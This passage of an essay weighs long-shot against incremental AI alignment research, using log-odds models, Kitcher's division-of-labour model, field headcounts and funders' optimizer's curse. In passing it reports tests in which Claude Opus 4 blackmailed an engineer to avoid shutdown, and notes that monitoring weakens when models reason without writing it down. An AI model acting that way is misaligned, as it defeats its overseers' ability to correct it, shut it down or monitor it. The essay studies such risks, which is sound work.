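| 12% (−2) | 27% | 26% | 21% |
| 50% (0) | 73% | 50% | 55% |
| 88% (+2) | 95% | 74% | 89% |

The curve is convex below a 50% chance of survival and concave above it. At the bottom of the curve, the steady project adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of survival, while the gamble more than triples it. At 50%, the steady project adds 23 points and the gamble adds nothing. When survival is already likely, the gamble is a very bad choice because it can lower the chance of survival much more than it can raise it.

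The gamble beats the steady project only if the starting chance is below about 10%. The long shot, which has the same average gain in log odds as the steady project, beats it only below about 6.5%. Karnofsky's estimate for a fairly bad scenario was already above 10%. Much of the disagreement about long shots may therefore be about how bad the situation is.

People who are unsure of the starting chance can choose the wrong project if they use only their average estimate. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 1.8% or 88% has an average estimate of 45%, far above either break-even point. But the long shot would raise that average by 5.5 percentage points and the steady project by 5.1. Nearly all of the long shot's gain comes from the 1.8% case, while most of the steady project's comes from the 88% case. The gamble would lower the average by 4.8 points. The long shot avoids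 this loss because it is assumed to leave the chance unchanged if it fails, an assumption that some research agendas may not meet.

Log odds also make a poor final goal. The gamble leaves the average log odds unchanged whatever the starting chance of survival, so a person who cared only about that average would be indifferent to the gamble even at 1.8%, where it triples the chance of survival. Yudkowsky defended log odds as a short-run measure for people who expect many later chances to improve their position.

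Yudkowsky also did not conclude that people in a desperate position should try desperate schemes. He warned that people who assume one convenient improbability usually go on to assume several, and that their schemes tend to do harm. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, discussed his pessimism and the log-odds goal but criticized his grim framing as demotivating. In card games, outs are the cards that could still win a losing hand, and a good player plays as if one of them will come. This advice is close to the case for long shots at the bottom of the curve, but it helps only players who know what their outs are.

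### Problems of unknown difficulty

The log-odds curve gives the value of a unit of progress but not the effort it takes. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled what extra effort achieves when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In his model, a problem of difficulty D is solved completely once total effort reaches D, and any less achieves nothing, which seems like the worst possible case for small contributions.

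But people working on such a problem rarely know D even to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposed treating every order of magnitude as about equally likely, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then:

chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose alignment needs between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, and every doubling of effort within that range adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000. If the field has spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, the next researcher-year has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of solving the problem. After 10,000 without success, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

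Marginal effort can be worthwhile even on an all-or-nothing problem, because nobody knows where the threshold is and any contribution might be the one that crosses it. Returns diminish as effort grows, but they don't fall to zero. The argument applies to both long shots and incremental work, as long as the work brings people closer to the threshold.

Cotton-Barratt gives some cases where the model fails. A problem may include a large amount of unavoidable routine work, and doing only part of it achieves nothing by itself. Nearly all the difficulty may also lie in one part of a problem, so progress on the other parts barely helps. Soares makes the same complaint about alignment, and if he is right, most of the field's researcher-years should not count towards z.

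In 2015 Cotton-Barratt extended the argument to fields with many separate problems, where results add up. He expected total progress to grow roughly with the logarithm of resources, because people tend to solve the easiest problems first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already reached the same rule after observing that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while scientific resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar pattern, though solving the easiest problems first may not be the only cause.

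Added effort may bring more progress in young fields than in mature ones. Roland Wagner-Döbler, cited by Cotton-Barratt, found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, four times the effort brings twice the progress. If alignment still follows that rule, adding people to incremental work produces more progress than the logarithmic rule would suggest. This is weak evidence, because counting good researchers is a rough way to measure progress.

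### How hard alignment looks so far

Many partial measures may be enough if alignment is easy, but they may all fall short together if it is very hard, as the steady agendas did when the bar was high. Arb Research's review labels agendas by the case they are meant for. It puts unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, under a pessimistic case. It puts control, which uses safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against them, under the worst case.

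Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was planning for different levels of alignment difficulty as early as 2023. In an easy case, existing training methods would largely suffice. In an intermediate case, alignment would take a lot of scientific and engineering work, which the company hoped to contribute to. In a hard case, alignment would be practically impossible, and Anthropic's job would be to gather evidence of this and warn the world. Chris Olah, one of its founders, later drew this range as a scale on which alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, a notoriously hard problem in theoretical computer science.

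In November 2025 Hubinger judged current models to be "pretty well aligned". He thought developers would very probably succeed if they only had to remove bad behaviour that they could easily detect, but he did not think the evidence had ruled out the Apollo level. Outer alignment had hardly been tested, because people could still check what models did by reading their outputs. Inner alignment had caused trouble, but so far in an easy form, since misaligned models often stated their bad intentions plainly.

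Early in 2024 Hubinger had estimated the chance of a catastrophic problem from each of three sources:

- Training on text alone produces a misaligned model: 5–10%.
- Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, happens to bring out a misaligned character: 10–15%.
- Extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, produces an agent that seeks power: 20–25%.

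By November 2025 he had lowered his estimate for text training to 1–5%, because even much larger models trained this way had remained text predictors rather than becoming agents. The danger from training on long tasks still worried him most, and developers had not yet done much of it. If the three dangers were independent and nothing else could go wrong, the midpoints of his original figures would give a 63% chance of avoiding all of them. That chance is in the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where steady progress is worth the most.

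Jan Leike, who leads another alignment team at Anthropic, was more optimistic a few months later. His evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) comes mainly from automated audits, in which one AI tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Leike had written a worried internal memo earlier in the year, which he admits has not held up well. He mainly concluded that simple interventions work very well.

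Leike also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on ways to oversee hard tasks with no clear right answer and made little progress. He and Hubinger therefore agree on which part of the problem is unsolved, and differ mostly in how confident they are that the field will solve it. They are colleagues, and Leike commented on Hubinger's essay before publication, so their agreement should not count as two independent readings of the evidence.

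Tests of agentic misalignment provide a good example of a simple intervention. In these tests, a model acting on its own in a fictional dilemma might misbehave, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. The training cases were quite different from the test, so the models had apparently learned something fairly general. Training on cases very like the test raised scores on it but did not improve results on separate audits.

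That contrast is good evidence for incremental work, because a modest change in training had wide effects. It also shows how a developer could be misled, since anyone who ran only the original test would have thought the narrower training had succeeded.

AI systems may soon do some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes "early positive signals" from AI agents that tried to fix ten alignment failures. The company did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worries Hubinger most.

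Anthropic also cautions that evaluations like Petri, its automated auditing tool, are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Leike calls automated audits very imperfect, though he knows of no better measure. Good scores on current models are therefore weak evidence about the hard cases, where alignment has to hold in situations nobody has checked. The easy end of Olah's scale looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but the Apollo level is still plausible too.

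### From rivals to stages

The wartime atomic bomb programme began as something close to a best-shot contest. Gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation were rival ways of enriching uranium, or raising its share of uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. Officials had passed over another method, liquid thermal diffusion, because it seemed unable to enrich uranium enough on its own.

By 1944 both favoured methods were in trouble. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, realised that thermal diffusion could help even if it enriched the uranium only slightly, because the electromagnetic plant would produce more from the enriched material. The programme quickly built a thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and in the spring of 1945 operators began to run all three methods in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about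 0.9%, gaseous diffusion raised it to about 23%, and electromagnetic separation raised it to about 89%.

The three stages contributed roughly 0.2, 3.5 and 3.3 units in log odds. The methods had been competitors, but their contributions now formed a sum, to which even the weakest added something. The electromagnetic plant had started out on natural uranium and could still have used it, only more slowly, so the process did not depend on every stage.

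An alignment agenda that partly succeeds could be useful in the same way, but only if other methods can use its results. The Oak Ridge plants easily met this condition because each took in uranium and put out more enriched uranium. An interpretability tool that detects some kinds of deception could improve monitoring or help the judge in a debate. It is less clear what a partial theory of agents would improve.

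## Crowding, neglect and approaches that fail together

The value of a second agenda depends on how often it would succeed in the cases where the leading one fails. With one popular agenda and one neglected one, the chance that at least one works is:

P(popular works) + P(popular fails) × P(neglected works, given that popular fails)

If one success is enough, a neglected agenda helps only when it works and the popular agenda fails. Suppose ten teams work on the popular agenda, which has a 30% chance of working, and an eleventh team would raise that to 30.5%, a gain of half a percentage point. The first team on a neglected agenda with an independent 5% chance of working would add 70% × 5%, or 3.5 points, which is seven times as much.

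But the neglected agenda might usually fail for the same reason as the popular one. Suppose its chance of success is still 5% overall, but only 1% when the popular agenda has failed. The new team then adds 0.7 percentage points. That is still slightly more than the eleventh team adds, but if the 1% were 0.7%, the two teams would add about the same amount.

An agenda can be uncrowded without being independent of the popular one, or the reverse, and headcounts are evidence only about crowding.

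### Shared assumptions

Many current safety methods, including automated audits and much monitoring, depend on reading what a model writes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that such methods may get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten teams each improved a different method of this kind, their attempts would not be independent, because the same change in models could weaken all ten methods. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity do not need the model to write anything down, though they could fail for other reasons.

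The most popular agenda, which Arb Research calls "iterative alignment", relies on more assumptions. It covers training on feedback and related ways of adjusting a model's behaviour. Besides making the assumptions about deception and human-like concepts, its supporters expect AI to develop fairly smoothly and alignment to be easier to achieve than the relevant capabilities. Any other agenda that relies on the same assumptions will tend to fail when iterative alignment fails, however few people work on it.

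Control, by contrast, is designed for the case where training has failed, so that failure should not lower its chance of success much. Yet most control research is incremental, so a funder who wants protection against the failure of the popular agenda may find it in another fairly conventional agenda, with much better odds than 5%.

Neglected ideas can also be closer to the mainstream than they look. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, on Arb Research's website, describes AE Studio's programme. The company looks for overlooked ideas that would make models both better aligned and more capable, and builds prototypes of them. The reviewers classify this as an engineering approach aimed at a case of average difficulty, and list iterative alignment as a related agenda. They left blank the field for which standard hard problems the programme would help solve. An overlooked training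 method may be original and still depend, like other training methods, on good behaviour carrying over to much more capable systems.

Nobody has measured how strongly the success of one alignment agenda depends on that of another. The closest substitute is a set of guesses described in Shallow Review's *Methodology*. For each agenda, the reviewers guessed which of a standard list of alignment problems it would affect if it succeeded, and how optimistic its assumptions were. Two agendas that tackle different problems under different assumptions are less likely to fail together, so funders can use these guesses to look for independent agendas. But the guesses are too rough to distinguish a 1% probability from a 5% one.

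### Dividing researchers between two methods

Philosophers of science have studied how a field should divide its researchers between rival approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with the photographs, so every chemist uses them, and "they are still working on the problem." Each chemist has chosen sensibly, but the field has left a workable method untried. The example resembles the discovery of DNA's structure, in which model-building was decisive.

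Kitcher also gives a real example, continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of drift. Kitcher thinks science was better off for this, even if the arguments against drift were good at the time and du Toit's choice was individually irrational.

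His model gives each method a return function, p(n), which is the chance that the method succeeds if n people work on it. The chance is zero with nobody, rises as people join, and levels off at a ceiling that no amount of effort can raise. One simple form is:

p(n) = ceiling × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here k measures how quickly a method approaches its ceiling as more people work on it. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two methods, a strong one with a ceiling of 60% and a weak one with a ceiling of 20%. Let k be 1/20 for both, so that the first 20 people bring a method to about 63% of its ceiling and the first 60 bring it to about 95%.

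If all 100 researchers choose the strong method, the field has a 59.6% chance of success. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 68 to 32, which gives 64.7%. If researchers care only about credit, and each successful method brings a fixed amount shared equally among those who used it, they will move between methods until the expected share is the same in both. This happens at about 85 to 15, where the chance of success is 63.5%.

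The credit-seekers do crowd into the strong method. One more researcher would add about five times as much to the weak method as to the strong one (0.19 percentage points against 0.04), but the total loss from crowding is only 1.2 points. The credit-seekers also do better than researchers who all pick the method most likely to work, because the larger share of credit in a smaller group draws some of them to the weak method.

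These results depend on how the two methods' chances of working are related. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both work. In the table's "usually fail together" column, the weak method is a fifth as likely to work when the strong one has failed as it is overall, as in the example of the 5% agenda.

| Researchers on strong and weak methods | Usually fail together | Independent | Never both work |
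|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 85 and 15 | 60.0% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| 68 and 32 | 59.3% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| 61 and 39 | 58.6% | 64.5% | 74.3% |
| 50 and 50 | 56.7% | 63.3% | 73.4% |

If the weak method works only when the strong one doesn't, neglecting it altogether loses almost 15 points. If the two usually fail together, the credit-seekers' split is about as good as any, and an even split is worse than ignoring the weak method. Whether the methods fail together matters much more here than the tendency to crowd.

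The size of the field matters too. For methods that never both work, Kitcher showed that N researchers should divide only if:

ln(strong ceiling / weak ceiling) < kN

With ceilings of 60% and 20%, the left side is about 1.1. For 100 researchers the right side is 5, so they should split between the two methods. For 20 researchers it is 1, so they should all use the strong method. All 100 researchers should also use the strong method if adding people helps each method ten times more slowly. A small field with a hard problem may therefore be right to concentrate on one method. The same two conclusions hold in this example if the methods are independent.

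Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass, where progress is slow at first, speeds up as a group forms, and slows again as the method nears its full potential. If such a method needs 20 people to reach its full potential, then under his formula the first researcher adds 0.7% of that potential and the tenth adds about 7.5%. This weakens the usual argument for neglected work, that the first person contributes the most. A lone researcher on an agenda that needs a team may achieve very little, which may make the agenda look worse than it is.

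### Credit, visibility and mavericks

Another philosopher, Michael Strevens, extended the argument about credit in 2003 by comparing reward schemes. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) explain two of them in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. Under one, which Strevens called Marge, researchers earn rewards in proportion to what each adds to their project's chance of success. In the worked case this leads to a split of 61 to 39, the best available if the methods never both work. Under the other, the priority rule, the first to make a discovery gets all the credit. Strevens argued that this rule brings a field close to the best division of effort.

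However, the priority rule depends on people being able to tell when a problem has been solved. Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer, which is reasonable for the structure of a molecule. But nobody can yet check whether a method would align an AI more capable than people. Alignment researchers therefore earn credit for papers, tools and test scores, which may not reflect an agenda's chance of solving the problem.

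Muldoon and Weisberg questioned a different assumption, that researchers know what everyone else in the field is doing. They simulated 500 scientists scattered over a 35-by-35 surface, where greater distance meant less communication. The scientists chose between an easier and a harder project with the same ceiling and the same total reward. Each calculated where they would add most, but counted only colleagues within a certain radius.

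When the scientists could see the whole field, they divided much as Strevens predicted. When they could see no farther than 12 units, most of them worked on the easier project, a severe misallocation. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist saw only a few colleagues and so thought the easier project still had room. The exact distances depend on how densely the scientists are packed, but the general result held under many settings. It suggests that public counts of who works on what are useful on their own, at least to researchers who want to work where they add most.

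Other models look at how long a field should stay divided. In Kevin Zollman's 2010 model, researchers choose between two treatments. Each tests the treatment that looks better so far and shares the results with others. If everyone hears everything at once, a run of unlucky early results can lead the whole group to drop the better treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Sharing results with fewer people or being somewhat stubborn helps by keeping some researchers on each treatment for longer, but too much of both can stop the group from ever agreeing. The model supports keeping an unpopular approach alive until the evidence is good enough, but not permanently assigning more people to it.

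*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) presents the model most favourable to unconventional researchers. Simulated scientists explore a landscape in which each location is a research approach and its height is the approach's importance. Some scientists ignore what others have done, "followers" favour approaches others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid those approaches. The mavericks did far better than the rest and made followers more productive in mixed groups.

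This argument for long shots has not held up. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified errors behind the conclusions and showed that deliberately seeking novel approaches need not be the best strategy. They also extended the model to more complex landscapes, where they doubted that scientists benefit from learning from one another. The maverick result is therefore poor evidence for unconventional research. Kitcher's basic point still holds, because it requires only diminishing returns and a second method that sometimes works when the first has failed.

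### How alignment effort is spread

According to Arb Research's review, more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, compared with 10 to 50 on unlearning and 15 on AE Studio's neglected approaches.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a more even distribution of people across research areas. The entries in its table add up to about 120 people in organisations classed under interpretability, 100 in those that mainly evaluate models, 11 in AI control, and 8 in the agent foundations groups that are still active. The total is about 600, so no area is close to a majority. But the analysis puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's counted staff appear under interpretability, and control research at the AI companies does not appear under control. The figures are also partly guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A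 commenter noticed that the estimates for past years were all higher than those the author gave in 2022, and inferred that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%.

The larger figure for iterative alignment is probably more relevant to crowding. A company engineer who makes a chatbot more reliable may not think of it as alignment research, but if the work raises the chance that training methods will succeed, it leaves less for the next alignment researcher to add. Engineers whose work only improves the current product should not count, but the headcount doesn't distinguish them from the others.

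Iterative alignment also covers several approaches, whereas model-building was a single one. The review's website calls it "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious", and the label includes methods used both during a model's first training and afterwards. Five hundred people are crowded if they all try variations on one idea, but they might not be if they are spread over dozens of ideas. Those ideas could still all fail together.

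Training programmes give an early sign of where effort is going. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors' research streams advertised by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, four programmes that pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Garg labelled each entry by theme to see where the field is training its next researchers, and describes the projects as bets by the people who offer them.

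A count of mentored projects shows what mentors want done next, while a list of papers shows what people chose to work on a year or more ago. But the count gives a project with one part-time student the same weight as a company team. Themes also overlap. SPAR's *Research Projects* (2026) lists 137 projects, and one on detecting harmful intentions inside a model is labeled as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability (tracing a network's internal workings), so adding up labels would count it three times. Arb Research's figures have a similar problem because one person can appear under several agendas.

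All these counts overrepresent work that is easy to see. Arb Research used only public information, and its reviewers admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. They were likely to miss early, half-formed long shots, so the smallest agendas may be somewhat less neglected than they look. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* gives a cruder estimate that more than 80% of full-time safety researchers do experiments rather than theory. This is one person's impression, but it fits the other figures.

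The number of people working on an agenda does not show how much one more would add. In Kitcher's model, that depends on the agenda's ceiling and how quickly it approaches that ceiling as people join, and nobody has good estimates of either for alignment. A comment on the *Field Growth Analysis* compares the field with the Human Genome Project, which had roughly 3,000 researchers, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which had roughly 2,000, though both figures came from a chatbot with web search. If alignment is a problem of that kind, even its largest agendas may be short of people. Studies of other sciences have measured crowding more directly, but they can't be used to estimate the ceiling for agent foundations.

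The field is also growing, which makes small gaps easy to fill. The *Field Growth Analysis* fits a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical staff, which implies about 125 more people in the next year. If a tenth of them joined the heuristic arguments agenda, they would more than double even the highest estimate of its size. In the worked case with 100 researchers, the first person to take up the weak method adds 0.39 points when everyone else is on the strong one, but the last person to join it in the best split adds only about 0.09. Neglect is therefore a good reason for some people to move, but as they do, it soon stops being a good reason for the typical researcher.

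### Why researchers gather where they do

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, writes that most alignment researchers work on easy problems rather than on those that might decide whether humanity survives. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He takes this claim largely as given, refers doubters to earlier essays, including Soares's, and tries to explain how the field got this way.

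His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice picks "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people's sensors have misled them. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob picks debate and produces some toy results. Funders keep paying Bob because they can see he is making progress on something, although it is very hard to measure how much his work helps humanity. When this happens across a field, the easier agendas fill up even if nobody intends it.

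Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. He imagines a third newcomer, Carol, who notices that if an AI tampers with the sensors, people cannot see their mistakes and learn from them. She wonders briefly whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. She can then tell herself that marginal progress is useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problem. This explanation is weaker than the selection argument. Wentworth admits that he is speculating about other people's thoughts, and many of those people would give the same reasons because they had thought carefully and believed them.

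AI companies also select among safety ideas. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One thinker's views rule out racing and another's might allow it, so the executive adopts the second thinker's ideas. Companies then hire people to carry out the plan. *What just happened?* similarly charges that a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm helped the three leading companies push towards powerful AI in the name of safety.

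In a more innocent version, companies hire for problems they have now. Two prominent interpretability teams have moved in that direction. Google DeepMind's team described its turn from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to matter immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both may be right. But when large teams change course together, a field can lose variety quickly, and no single team has to take that loss into account.

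Mentoring probably reinforces the pattern, because newcomers learn the methods of the people who teach them. Respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, governance, and tests of models' outward behaviour. They commonly complained that the field had relied too much on theoretical argument. Mentors with these tastes will offer few projects in agent foundations. It is less clear how far their choices shape later careers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses more than 600 former fellows, still lists which programmes feed which AI companies as an open question.

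A critical reviewer, writing below Wentworth's essay, argues that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning that people are right to work where effort produces more progress. The reviewer accepts that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy, but says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cites Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway.

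*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* supports the reply with the history of AI. It argues that deep learning, the method behind current models, advanced through experiments, "dumb hacks and intuitions" and hardly at all through sophisticated theory, so alignment will probably be solved the same way. The essay is therefore very sceptical of ARC's heuristic arguments. The precedent deserves some weight, but those experiments had quick and reliable feedback, since an engineer could see at once whether a model had become better at translating. Wentworth is worried about the part of alignment where people can't tell whether a method has worked.

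Wentworth's selection model cannot settle the dispute, because it predicts the same crowding whether or not the popular agendas are valuable. Wentworth himself says that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model. The model shows that an agenda's size and productivity are weak evidence of its importance, and much the same applies to small agendas. Alice leaves a hard problem because she sees that she is stuck, but the people who stay include some who have found a way forward and some who haven't noticed that they are stuck.

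Some people at the companies do work on the hard part. Leike's team spent months on overseeing hard tasks and made little progress, which looks more like Alice's experience than like flinching from difficulty. Unlike most newcomers on short grants, though, an established team can survive a year with few results. If selection is the main problem, longer funding may help more than urging researchers to be ambitious.

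Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He thinks the hard problems need roughly the skill of a physicist with a doctorate, and that university clubs have mostly supplied ordinary science students, who can't see how to start. On this view, sending the typical newcomer to a neglected agenda would produce more Alices, and only a team with rare abilities would gain the 3.5 points in the opening example.

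He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present field. Zollman's model partly supports this, since a group that hears less from the majority is slower to abandon an idea after early disappointments. But in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, scientists who saw only their neighbours all chose the easier project. A separate community would do best to judge for itself which ideas are promising while still watching where everyone else is working.

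## Hits-based giving and its evidence

If funders mostly reward visible progress, as Wentworth complains, long shots need a funder who will pay for work that may produce no visible results for years. Holden Karnofsky wrote in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy that the foundation was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if its expected value was high enough. He suspected that high-risk philanthropy is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes account for much of the good and make up for many failures.

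Expected value alone does not favour risk. Karnofsky would be indifferent between a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 early deaths and one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He still expected the best grants to be risky, for three reasons. Some past philanthropists took large risks and achieved enormous things. Foundations don't have to make a profit or answer to voters, so they are better placed than companies or governments to back ideas that are new, slow or hard to explain. And venture capitalists, who also divide a fixed sum among uncertain projects, make most of their money from a few investments.

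Karnofsky then asked which of a careful funder's usual rules would have excluded the greatest successes, and dropped those rules. He would not require strong evidence, since good evidence is expensive and ideas backed by it have usually attracted other funders already. He would not wait for experts to agree, or expect to justify every grant fully in writing. He thought a decision many people can accept is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be exceptional, so he wanted the person who knew a field best to set its strategy, and he preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions. He was also reluctant to disregard advice from friends, because the people whose judgement he valued most were often people he knew socially.

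These habits remove many of the checks that would normally stop a bad grant, and Karnofsky admitted that they carry a real risk of overconfidence. His main safeguard was deep knowledge, because if a funder with only a superficial understanding backs exciting projects that nobody else supports, it will tend to pick ones that others rejected for good reasons. He also thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed with the foundation. The approach therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise of the argument for long shots, that someone can recognise the promising ones in advance.

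### The rewritten version

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a rewrite of Karnofsky's original under the foundation's new name, keeps the example of the 500 deaths and most of the habits he described. It also says that the foundation has no inherent preference for high or low risk. Karnofsky said much the same, but he expected the numbers to often favour risky grants.

In the rewrite, the foundation is more cautious about those numbers. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and notes that failed bets can have real downsides. Uncertainty can therefore be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, but the foundation now expects many grants to turn out about as well as predicted, some to achieve nothing, and a few to do a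 disproportionate share of the good.

It also tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and legible outputs, and turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. This sensibly guards against wishful thinking, but the condition is harder for some agendas to meet than for others. Experiments on current models can meet it easily, but a new theory of agents may not, because, as Braun said, ambitious proposals typically lack good short-term milestones.

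### The highest estimate is usually too high

A funder can overrate its best option even if its estimates are right on average. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average overestimate grows to about two standard deviations.

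The problem is worse for long shots because they are harder to judge. Suppose a funder compares ten incremental agendas with ten long shots. In both groups the true values average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The funder's errors average zero, but their standard deviation is 0.25 for the incremental agendas and 1 for the long shots.

| | Top-rated incremental agenda | Top-rated long shot |
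|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 1.86 | 2.72 |
| Average true value | 1.69 | 1.34 |

The long shot looks almost 50% better than the incremental agenda but is worth about 20% less. A funder who simply picked the highest estimate would usually back a long shot and, on average, do worse than one who ignored long shots altogether.

The standard remedy is to pull each estimate back towards the average of its group:

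corrected value = average + (estimate − average) × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. The last factor is 0.8 for the incremental agendas, so the funder should believe most of what their estimates suggest, but it is only 0.2 for the long shots.

Supporters of long shots could object that the example gives both groups the same spread of true values, when the case for long shots is that their results vary more. If the true values of the long shots had a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated one would be worth 2.09 on average and would be the better choice. The break-even standard deviation is about 0.75. But a funder sees only the estimates, which combine real differences with errors. Widely varying ratings may mean that some of the long shots are excellent, or only that the funder is bad at rating them.

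The same error in estimating a probability distorts expected value more when the probability is small. Overestimating a 40% chance of success by four percentage points inflates an agenda's expected value by a tenth, while overestimating a 1% chance by the same amount makes the agenda look five times as good as it is. A 1% chance can't be underestimated by four points, because a probability can't fall below zero.

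The bias also occurs outside philanthropy. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, often sees it in early medical research, where teams use small samples to decide which of several options to study further.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 743 forecasts that the foundation's staff had made when recommending grants and later scored. Events that staff thought at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight such forecasts. Events to which they gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time. This doesn't show that staff underrate long shots, because they make forecasts about outcomes they feared as well as ones they hoped for.

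Prieto also found that staff were much better at choosing sensible probabilities on average than at predicting which events would happen. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, and usually scored their own. About half covered two years or less, and many concerned things like hiring or whether the foundation would want to renew the grant. The forecasts are a fair test of how well staff predict a grantee's next steps, but provide little evidence about their ability to predict a breakthrough.

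### The successes on the list

The largest success cited in either version of the essay is the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poor countries from the 1960s onwards. Both versions repeat the claim that it saved about a billion people from starvation. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, instead measured its effects on harvests and incomes. They compared crops that received new varieties early with crops that received them late or not at all, and found that the new varieties raised yields of food crops by 44% between 1965 and 2010. They estimated that a ten-year delay would have left income per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010 and cost a total of $83 trillion. That is far more than the research cost, so the Green Revolution was a hit even if the figure of a billion lives is exaggerated.

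It is less clear that the Green Revolution was a long shot. The Rockefeller Foundation had been paying for wheat research in Mexico since the late 1940s. The international institutes that followed in the 1960s, funded by Rockefeller, the Ford Foundation and national aid agencies, applied known genetics on a much larger scale. Gollin and colleagues report that India's national rice programme made a few dozen crosses between varieties a year around 1960, while the new rice institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 in its early years. The institute made the cross behind its first great success within weeks of starting. The problem was badly neglected, but by then the method had a good chance of working.

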